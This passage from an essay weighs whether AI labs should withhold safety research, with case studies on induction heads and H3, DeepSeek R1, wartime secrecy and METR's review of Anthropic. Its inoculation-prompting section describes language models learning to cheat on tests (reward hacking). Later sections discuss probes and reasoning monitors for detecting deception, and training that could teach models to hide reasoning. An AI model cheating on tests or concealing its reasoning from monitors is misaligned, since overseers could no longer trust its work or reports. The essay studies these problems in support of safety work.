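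The argument justifies staying near the frontier but not advancing it, which is a serious weakness. A company six months behind the leader could do most of the research Anthropic described. When the leading company advances, it creates the more powerful model that its safety researchers then need to study, and gives competitors a reason to hurry. Anthropic could reply, as Bostrom's argument suggests, that a longer lead leaves more time to install and test safeguards, but the extra time improves safety only if the leader slows down to use it.

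White's letter suggests some willingness to do so. White recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", and has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. White wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps in this direction. A speed limit that applied to every developer would restrict the leaders most, so supporting one fits the wish to slow AI progress better than keeping training methods secret does. It would also make a leader that pauses less likely to lose its place, so it would appeal to a company with commercial motives as well.

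## How much delay withholding buys

Withholding a result delays other developers only if they would have used it, and only until it leaks or somebody else finds it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a published paper had been withheld, so the evidence comes from tracing how people used published results and timing how quickly rivals matched secret ones. The best-known published case is Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a 2022 network design that drew on interpretability research.

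### From induction heads to Hungry Hungry Hippos

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which tried to explain how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. They gave safety as their motive, saying that people who understood a model's internal structure might be able to fix its current problems and anticipate later ones.

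Olsson and colleagues studied a mechanism they called the induction head. Suppose "Inspector Varga" appears in a story and the model later reaches the word "Inspector" again. One part of the network has already tagged each word with the word before it, so "Varga" is tagged "Inspector". The induction head finds a word whose tag matches the current word, in this case "Varga", and makes it a more likely continuation. They examined 34 models and argued that such heads might account for most of what models learn from their context. The evidence was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

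Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer relies on attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes much less computation for long texts, but these models had been worse at language than transformers.

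To find out why, the team gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the perplexity of larger versions of the same designs on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

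| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The team concluded that the older state space models could not recall what came just after a particular token or compare tokens with each other. H3 does both by combining two state space models. One stores only the last few tokens, and the other holds information for the rest of the text. A multiplication between them passes a value into long-term storage only if the right key came just before it, and a second multiplication retrieves the value when the key appears again.

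H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers outperformed the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.8% on a set of language tests, while two transformers of the same size averaged 54.6% and 55.5%.

However, interpretability contributed less to the hybrid's success than it seems. Fu and colleagues also tested a hybrid of attention and Gated State Spaces, the design that had done badly on the induction head task, and this second hybrid reached 19.8. Most of the first hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer. The insight from induction heads made a large difference only to the version without attention.

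The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought H3 to the attention of safety researchers in 2023. Its author expected that H3 and its successor Hyena would "probably not shorten AI timelines much" and thought this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. But the case made a theoretical worry real, and the author was no longer sure whether publishing interpretability research was worth the risk. One commenter replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but none of those advances had lasted as models grew. The commenter also cautioned that if very few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

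### H3's descendants

H3 did not last, but parts of it were carried into *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which combined H3's block with a standard piece of the transformer and used induction heads as one of its tests. Tri Dao had also been a lead author of H3. Mamba's 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

The short convolution, H3's memory for the last few tokens, spread furthest. It replaces each token's internal signal with a weighted sum of that signal and those of the few tokens before it. Mamba, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet all took it from H3, according to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) then extended Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention and mixed it with ordinary attention. The paper reports that this mixture got better results than full attention with the same training recipe, and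 ran up to six times as fast on very long texts.

That design is now in use near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention, with weights that anyone can download. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, as do 69 layers of the November update, K3.1 Pro. The 2023 forecast about this type of architecture therefore now looks wrong.

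It would still be wrong to call K3 a product of safety research. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces K3's main memory mechanism through linear attention and DeltaNet, a line of work that does not include H3, and mentions the short convolution only as one step in preparing the input. Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, but this figure also includes gains from better data, a different way of dividing the model into specialised parts, and other changes.

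*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba could not learn associative recall without its short convolution. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models and found that a broader method, which mixes neighbouring tokens at four points in each layer, saves about 30% of the training text an 8-billion-parameter transformer needs to reach a given score. H3's short convolution can account for only part of that saving, because it corresponds to just one of the four points and the method also changes how the model keeps track of word order. Adding the component late seems not to work. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports no gain from adding it to an already trained 8-billion-parameter model, and a smaller model failed to train properly with it.

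The tests are also still in use. *MDN* (2026) evaluates new designs on a version of associative recall, and describes Kimi Delta Attention as specifically optimized for it.

### If Anthropic had kept quiet

If Anthropic had withheld its work on induction heads, most of the ideas behind H3 would still have been available. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural network memory. Linear attention, which loosely inspired H3's structure, was also public.

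The short convolution already existed too. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary search at Google that generated about 25,000 variants of the transformer and kept those that learned fastest. One of the two most useful changes it found was a short convolution on the signals that attention compares and copies. The paper came out in September 2021, six months before the Anthropic paper, and the search needed no theory of why the change worked. Together, Primer's changes cut the compute needed to train one model with 500 million parameters by a factor of about four.

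Olsson and colleagues made a similar change, but to test their theory. They blended the label attention uses to find each token with the label of the token before it. This made single-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, much better at learning from context. Two large models of 2026, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have short convolutions in the same place. Readers of the Anthropic paper could have taken the idea from this experiment, but it had already appeared in *Primer*.

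Publishing a result does not guarantee that people will read it, either, so it may speed up fewer people than its discoverers fear. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier part of Allen-Zhu's series, credits Mamba and gated linear attention for its use of convolutions. Its authors learned of *Primer*, which Google had published about four years earlier, only after releasing their own paper.

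Withholding the 2022 paper might have delayed H3 by some months, or led its designers to diagnose the problem in another way. It is very unlikely to have delayed Kimi K3 noticeably, since more than three years passed between H3 and K3, and several groups were working throughout on forms of attention that need less compute. Anthropic would also have had to start withholding earlier, because it had already described induction heads in a previous paper.

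The case does support one of the worries behind secrecy. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists H3 among the field's successes at improving models, but says that interpretability has not yet come close to its goal of making AI safer. If so, architecture researchers found a use for induction heads before safety researchers did.

A more direct case involves sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into simpler ones that people can often interpret. Anthropic and others applied them to language models in 2023, partly in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin and colleagues (2025) used one to find signals in a reasoning model that accompanied doubt, exploration and reflection. When they amplified these signals, the model wrote about 20% more reasoning and scored 2.2% higher on reasoning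 tests. This capability side effect is real but small, and developers already had simpler ways to make a model think for longer.

### How long rivals take to catch up

Few people were looking for the finding in the H3 case, but a method with obvious commercial value attracts much more effort. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning for the reasons described earlier. It also withheld the training method. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper explaining how to train such a model.

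The core of DeepSeek's method was simple. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. One version used no human examples of reasoning, and its score on a demanding mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

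The secret probably lasted longer than four months. In November 2023, Reuters reported on what seems to have been an early stage of the project, so OpenAI may have had the main idea for more than a year before DeepSeek published. But in February 2024, well before o1 appeared, DeepSeek described the learning algorithm it later used for R1, and it may already have been heading in the same direction.

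OpenAI also gave away information when it released o1, announcing that it had trained the model by large-scale reinforcement learning and that performance rose with more training and more time to think. This was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because competent rivals then knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a copy. Rivals can learn from a product even if no employee leaks anything, so a company that wants to keep a method secret for longer may also have to keep the resulting model off the market.

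The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a broader, cruder measure. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On some tasks there may be no gap. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 overtook every closed model on a blind test of web programming within hours of its launch in July.

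These figures do not show how long secrets last. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and a developer that knows every method may still lag because it cannot get enough chips. Moonshot was so short of chips after K3's launch that it stopped accepting new subscribers. A chip shortage makes the lag longer than the time the methods stay secret. The lag can also be shorter than that time, because a developer can copy a closed model's behaviour without learning how its maker trained it, or reach the same score by a different method. The comparison also starts when a closed model goes on sale, by which time its maker may have known the underlying methods for many months.

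### Staff and intruders

A secret can also get out without being rediscovered. Conjecture's leak calculation, covered earlier, concerns employees who talk, but some employees steal. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with technology companies in China.

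Ordinary job changes probably shorten the delay more than theft does. California, where most American frontier developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves to a rival cannot lawfully take documents but will remember which approaches worked and which failed. Knowing that an approach failed can be especially valuable, and it is almost impossible to prove that someone used that knowledge.

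Outsiders can also steal withheld research. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but a discussion among colleagues may contain everything a rival needs to use a withheld alignment idea. OpenAI did not announce the breach at the time, which suggests that a laboratory may also continue to bear the disadvantages of secrecy long after an idea has leaked.

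### The graphite measurements of 1940

Supporters of secrecy take their favorite example from nuclear physics. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Carbon absorbed few enough to make graphite, a cheap form of carbon, a promising moderator. Their colleague Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought the request absurd but agreed.

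In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in early 1941 and got a figure that was much too high, probably because of impurities in the graphite. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 2000 that Bothe's error had turned the Germans away from graphite. If that is right, Szilard's request for secrecy may have been very useful, because a published American figure would have shown Bothe that something was wrong. However, the historian Mark Walker writes in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities were to blame. According to Walker, army officials understood that sufficiently pure graphite would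 work, but judged it too expensive to produce when Norwegian heavy water seemed adequate. If so, the Germans already knew the essential fact and the American silence probably changed little, though a firm figure from Fermi might have made the expense look more worthwhile.

Even on the more favourable account, secrecy worked because conditions were unusual. Very few people knew the figure, a war soon stopped most scientific exchange between the two sides, and the Germans had few experts and little material to spare for repeating the work. By contrast, an AI developer that doubts a published result, or suspects an unpublished one, can often run a small version of the experiment within days. Withholding papers in the 1940s also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the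 Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### A model of how long a secret lasts

The delay depends on how likely it is that a withheld result will leak or that somebody else will find and publish it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the chance of this is 10% each month. The secret then lasts 10 months on average (1 ÷ 0.1). Most secrets end sooner, because a few long-lived ones pull up the average. About 48% survive seven months, 28% a year and 8% two years.

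If leaks account for 3 of the 10 percentage points and rediscovery for the other 7, perfect security would extend the average delay only to about 14 months, because rediscovery does not depend on how well the laboratory guards its files.

The monthly chance that someone else finds a withheld result will vary greatly from one result to another. If dozens of companies are looking for it, the chance might be 30%, which gives an average delay of about three months. For an obscure theoretical idea, it might be 2%, which gives an average of just over four years. MIRI's plan to wait and learn more before publishing makes sense only for the obscure idea, which has a 30% chance of staying secret for five years. If the monthly chance of discovery were 10%, the chance of five years of secrecy would be only 0.2%. The results that would speed others up the most are often the ones they are already looking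 for.

Keeping a result secret for ten months delays AI by less than ten months, and the size of the delay depends on what the result does. A training method that puts every developer two months ahead is a one-off saving. While it stays secret, other developers reach each milestone two months later than they otherwise would. Once it is out, they catch up, and later milestones are not delayed. If a result instead makes research 10% faster for as long as people use it, ten months of secrecy sets other developers back about one month, which they never recover. H3 and most other efficiency improvements are closer to the one-off kind. Secrecy has a more lasting effect on tools that speed up research, provided that the laboratory does not use them itself to advance the frontier.

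A short delay can still be useful if it comes at the right time, such as while governments are negotiating safety rules or a laboratory is finishing a safeguard. But a laboratory can rarely choose the timing, because it does not control when others will find the result.

### When several groups have the same result

The model so far covers only one laboratory's decision. Now suppose that five groups have independently found the same result, and that each has a 20% chance of deciding to publish it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it comes out is 67%. If one group commits to never publishing, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will.

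This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to guess whether it would do good. Suppose publishing would do moderate harm. Most groups will see this, but the most optimistic group may conclude that publishing would help, and one publication is enough to cause the harm. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is badly wrong, even if all are equally careful and have the same goals.

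Physicists had faced this problem a year before the graphite decision. In early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade researchers in America, Britain and France to keep quiet about the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, since a chain reaction depends on them. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and in April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each split nucleus. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The American groups saw no point in holding back alone and published their own measurements.

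Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act on their own judgement than they would be if they were the only ones who could act. They can share their evidence, vote, or consider what it implies if everyone else with the same result has chosen to stay silent. In the invented example, requiring the support of three of the five groups for publication would reduce the chance of release from 67% to about 6%.

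Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If publishing would do good and each of five groups has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 67% of the time. The veto that Conjecture gives each member of a secret project has this weakness.

Like Conjecture's leak arithmetic, these calculations assume independence. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often share funders, so one group publishing alone is less likely than calculated. The harder problem is that the groups must know about each other to hold a vote. A laboratory that keeps a result secret usually doesn't know whether four others have it too, and asking them would reveal the secret.

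## What withholding costs research progress

Laboratories that keep results from each other can do the same work twice. In October 2025, separate groups published the same method for stopping a language model from learning to cheat. They had learned of each other's work in time to agree on a name and release their papers together, according to the forum post *Inoculation prompting*.

Inoculation prompting deals with flawed training examples. Suppose a programming exercise asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of any number, but tests it only on the number 10. A cheating solution returns 2 every time and passes. A model trained on many such solutions learns to cheat. To reduce this, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples to write code that works only on the given test. The model then learns to cheat when told to, and cheats less when the developer later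 leaves the instruction out.

Filtering, which removes dangerous material such as details of biological weapons from a model's training text, is probably another case of duplicated work. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), an outside researcher complained that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reveal so little about their training that nobody knows whether they filter. OpenAI had disclosed that it reused GPT-4o's filters for a later model, but researchers elsewhere who wanted to study filtering still had to build their own.

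Mistakes also survive longer when outsiders can't criticise the work, as may have happened in MIRI's closed programme. Other developers can't adopt a safety method they don't know about, and other researchers can't build on it. Nobody seems to have measured how much follow-on work withholding prevents in alignment research, but economists have measured this in other fields.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

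During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, including applications for radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders at once at the end of November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure how secrecy affected later inventions.

Officials chose the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents filed early in the war, which usually stayed secret for years, with those filed in 1945, which stayed secret for months. He measured each group against public patents of the same type and year. As a further check, he looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not.

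Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. By another estimate, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that had not been made secret showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. Other inventors did build on the secret inventions, but they started late.

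Secrecy also kept inventions off the market. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 included about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret ones. Secrecy did keep ideas from spreading, as intended. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through books and other patents, and found that their use jumped only in 1945.

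Gross found no detectable loss of citations for the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people. This is encouraging for those who want to share alignment results gradually, but the contractors also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not explain the difference.

Firms that received many wartime secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Alignment researchers who can't publish might move to other subjects for similar reasons. But the firms also lost patent rights and sales, whereas a laboratory that chooses to withhold a result can still use it.

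### Genes and mice

Restrictions can slow research even when anyone can read the result. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA and released a draft in 2001. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but companies that wanted to develop products from it had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest.

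Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with the other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap would have existed anyway, because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical value. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on them increased once the restriction ended. In a third test, Williams compared 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications suggested that the two groups were equally promising. Williams concluded that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development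 by 20 to 30%.

The third test also suggests that a short restriction can have a lasting effect. Scientists were soon publishing similar numbers of papers each year on the two groups of genes, but they had linked fewer of the genes freed in 2003 to a trait or disease, and that group was still behind when the data ended. Nobody had done extra work to make up for the lost year. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction, although the gap was statistically clear only in some years.

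If alignment research works in the same way, safety researchers will not catch up immediately when a secret comes out. Capability researchers won't either, so secrecy might delay them longer than one would estimate by assuming they catch up instantly.

The comparison with Celera is imperfect. Companies knew about Celera's genes and were probably put off by the difficulty of agreeing on a price. Hiding a result altogether would presumably discourage follow-on work more. Williams also took Celera's existence as given, although the hope of profit may have sped up the sequencing. Similarly, a frontier developer might spend less on safety research if it had to give all the results to its rivals.

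*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied what happens when access becomes easier. In the late 1990s, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice to which DuPont held rights. The study compared follow-on research using these mice with research using mice that the agreements did not affect, before and after the change.

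Research on the newly accessible mice increased. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study put the rise in citations at 20 to 40%. Murray and colleagues also found that openness brought in new researchers and more varied research, and that scientists did not create fewer new kinds of engineered mice.

A variety of unexpected lines of research is welcome in biology, but it is part of what worries people about publishing alignment research. The paper "Hungry Hungry Hippos" is an example of such unexpected research, by people who wanted to build better neural networks.

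### The scientific split of 1914

The largest interruption covered by these studies came with the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late or not at all, conferences excluded scientists from the other side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues in Germany and its former allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

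The share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, so the share probably fell because they had not seen the newer work, rather than because they refused to cite it.

To find out whether this mattered, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on leading foreign research with those who had depended on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on work from the other camp, unlike American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held when the researchers allowed for disruption that affected whole fields or camps, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. They also found no sign in obituaries that the scientists who had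 relied on foreign research were more likely to die.

Losing access to the most important papers did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%, and productive scientists lost far more than less productive ones. Withholding a few excellent alignment papers might therefore do more damage than withholding many ordinary ones. But the scientists of 1914 lost access to nearly all research from the other side for years, which is a much larger loss than one laboratory withholding one method.

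These studies all count lost follow-on work as a cost, but a laboratory that withholds an alignment result for fear of side effects wants to prevent some of that work. The studies don't show how the loss would divide between safety and capabilities research. If secrecy reduced both by a quarter, it would still slow capabilities work, as its supporters want, but it may well reduce safety research more. A frontier developer has the staff and chips to rediscover a result or find a substitute, while an independent alignment researcher often does not. Gross's finding that secrecy affected large firms less than small ones is consistent with this, although it concerns firms whose own inventions became secret.

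### Methods that spread, and one that needed correcting

There is some direct evidence that developers use each other's published safety work. One example involves probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal signals for signs of misuse or deception. The model computes these signals anyway, so running a probe takes much less compute than having another language model read every answer. Anthropic researchers published a proposal for low-compute misuse detectors of this sort in 2025. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites it both for the general idea and for a way of averaging a probe's readings.

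Google might have built its probes without Anthropic's help. Researchers had been using probes to study networks since at least 2016, and several other groups had recently turned them into safety monitors. Anthropic's paper probably saved a competitor some work, which is a modest benefit.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has also spread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, describes how OpenAI checks the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists this monitoring as a possible safeguard. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that models should reason in ways people can understand, and that developers should be careful about training that might teach models to hide their reasoning.

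Z.ai's answer about hidden reasoning closely matches OpenAI's, so both companies may have chosen the same option in a questionnaire. The answer is therefore weak evidence about what Z.ai does. Still, Z.ai is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it would not have learned of the idea if the Forum's members had shared it only with each other.

Inoculation prompting shows how publication can improve a method. In one of the original papers, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in capitals but still answered in English, so it seemed to have learned only one of the habits. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that Anthropic then used the method to prevent wider misbehavior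 in a model that had learned to cheat.

Later work found that the method was less selective than it looked. If every training example contains the same instruction, the model may learn to show its new behaviors only when that instruction is present. Removing the instruction then suppresses the good behaviors along with the bad ones. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that an arbitrary fixed instruction could have a similar effect, and that varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced the problem.

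*Don't Inoculate Everything*, from the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, found a related weakness. Unwanted behaviour sometimes still appeared and wanted behaviour partly disappeared, because the training data never showed the model how to behave without the instruction. The proposed solution is to keep the instruction for suspect examples and give varied, ordinary prompts to examples known to be safe. Developers need few safe examples because they can reuse them.

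These findings corrected the original claim without overturning it. A company working alone might have noticed the problem, but only by looking for a flaw in a method that appeared to work. Until then, it could have kept using the first version and overestimated how precisely it was shaping its models. Inoculation prompting may also advance capabilities, since it could let developers train on flawed data they would otherwise throw away. Anyone considering withholding it for that reason would have had to weigh that risk against losing the corrections.

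### How much safety research developers publish

The Future of Life Institute has also counted the companies' publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. The count includes work on interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not the reports that accompany new models. The figures for 2026 run to the end of May.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
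|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind published slightly fewer papers in 2025, the year its scientists complained about tighter publication rules, but it was publishing faster again in early 2026. The rules therefore don't seem to have stopped it from publishing safety research. A count of published papers can't show how many papers were delayed, lost important details or never appeared.

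Broader definitions give much larger counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and found 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. If citations reflect usefulness, other researchers would lose more from a withheld company paper than from a typical university one, much as scientists in 1914 suffered most from losing access to the top 1% of research.

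Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies increasingly keep findings internal and have commercial reasons to avoid certain subjects. Only 4% of the company papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation or the use of AI in medicine and finance. The share was only slightly higher for university papers, at 6%, so commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

It is even harder to work out what share of a company's research is about safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tried to estimate this from the companies' websites and found that Anthropic's share was falling. A reader pointed out that it had missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and the author agreed to revise it. Other readers pointed out that companies publish little of their work on improving frontier models, so no revision could make the balance of their publications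 a good guide to the balance of their research.

### How much lost research a delay is worth

Suppose withholding a result delays dangerous AI by ten days but also sets back safety research elsewhere. If safety researchers work at their usual pace during the extra ten days, and only their total progress matters, withholding is worthwhile as long as it sets them back by less than ten days of progress.

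But a day of delay may be worth more or less than a day of safety research. As Anthropic has argued, some safety research requires very capable models. If half of safety research has to wait for better models, a day of delay brings only half a day of progress. Delay also gives governments time to pass laws and companies time to improve their security. If a day of these preparations is worth two days of safety research, and no research has to wait for better models, a day of delay is worth three days of safety research.

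| Situation | Value of one day's delay, in days of safety research | Loss at which a ten-day delay stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Half of safety research waits for better models | 0.5 | 5 days |
| All safety research continues as usual | 1 | 10 days |
| It continues, and other preparations also benefit | 3 | 30 days |

To estimate the loss, suppose 10% of safety researchers could have used the result, it stays secret for 300 days, and secrecy reduces those researchers' output by 25%, the middle of Williams's range. The field then loses 0.10 × 0.25 × 300 = 7.5 days of progress. Withholding the result is a mistake in the first situation and worthwhile in the other two.

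People who expect a few good ideas to solve alignment will probably think safety research is scarcer than time, so they will give up little of it to gain a delay. Those who think the world needs a treaty first will care more about time, because another alignment paper does little to speed up negotiations. MIRI has turned to campaigning for an international agreement, which suggests that it now holds the second view.

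By Paul Christiano's figures, covered earlier, delay is worth even more, with each day of it worth about ten days of safety research. A ten-day delay would therefore justify losing up to 100 days of research, and an 18-hour delay would justify losing 7.5 days. But withholding the paper on induction heads, for example, might not have caused even an 18-hour delay.

The calculation also leaves out developers who would have used the result to make their own systems safer. If one of them builds a dangerous system while the method is still secret, it won't have the method, and an extra ten days may do little to make up for that. The laboratory could share the method just before that happens, but it would need to know how close its rivals were.

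## Whether outsiders can check and trust what is withheld

Anyone weighing a delay against lost research needs facts that usually only the laboratory has, such as what the withheld result does and how much it speeds up the laboratory's own work. Outsiders must either trust the laboratory or rely on someone who has seen the evidence. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR took on that role at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research.

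The speed of AI research matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to prepare safeguards. But publishing evidence of that speed would also help rivals build more capable AI, because a rival that learned which parts of Anthropic's research had sped up, and why, would know where to put its own effort.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage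 from its report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (roughly, those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one. METR's main estimate is that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, equivalent to going from 10 points a year to 19. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

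| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. METR also guessed, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, other causes would account for a rise of about 20%.

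### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

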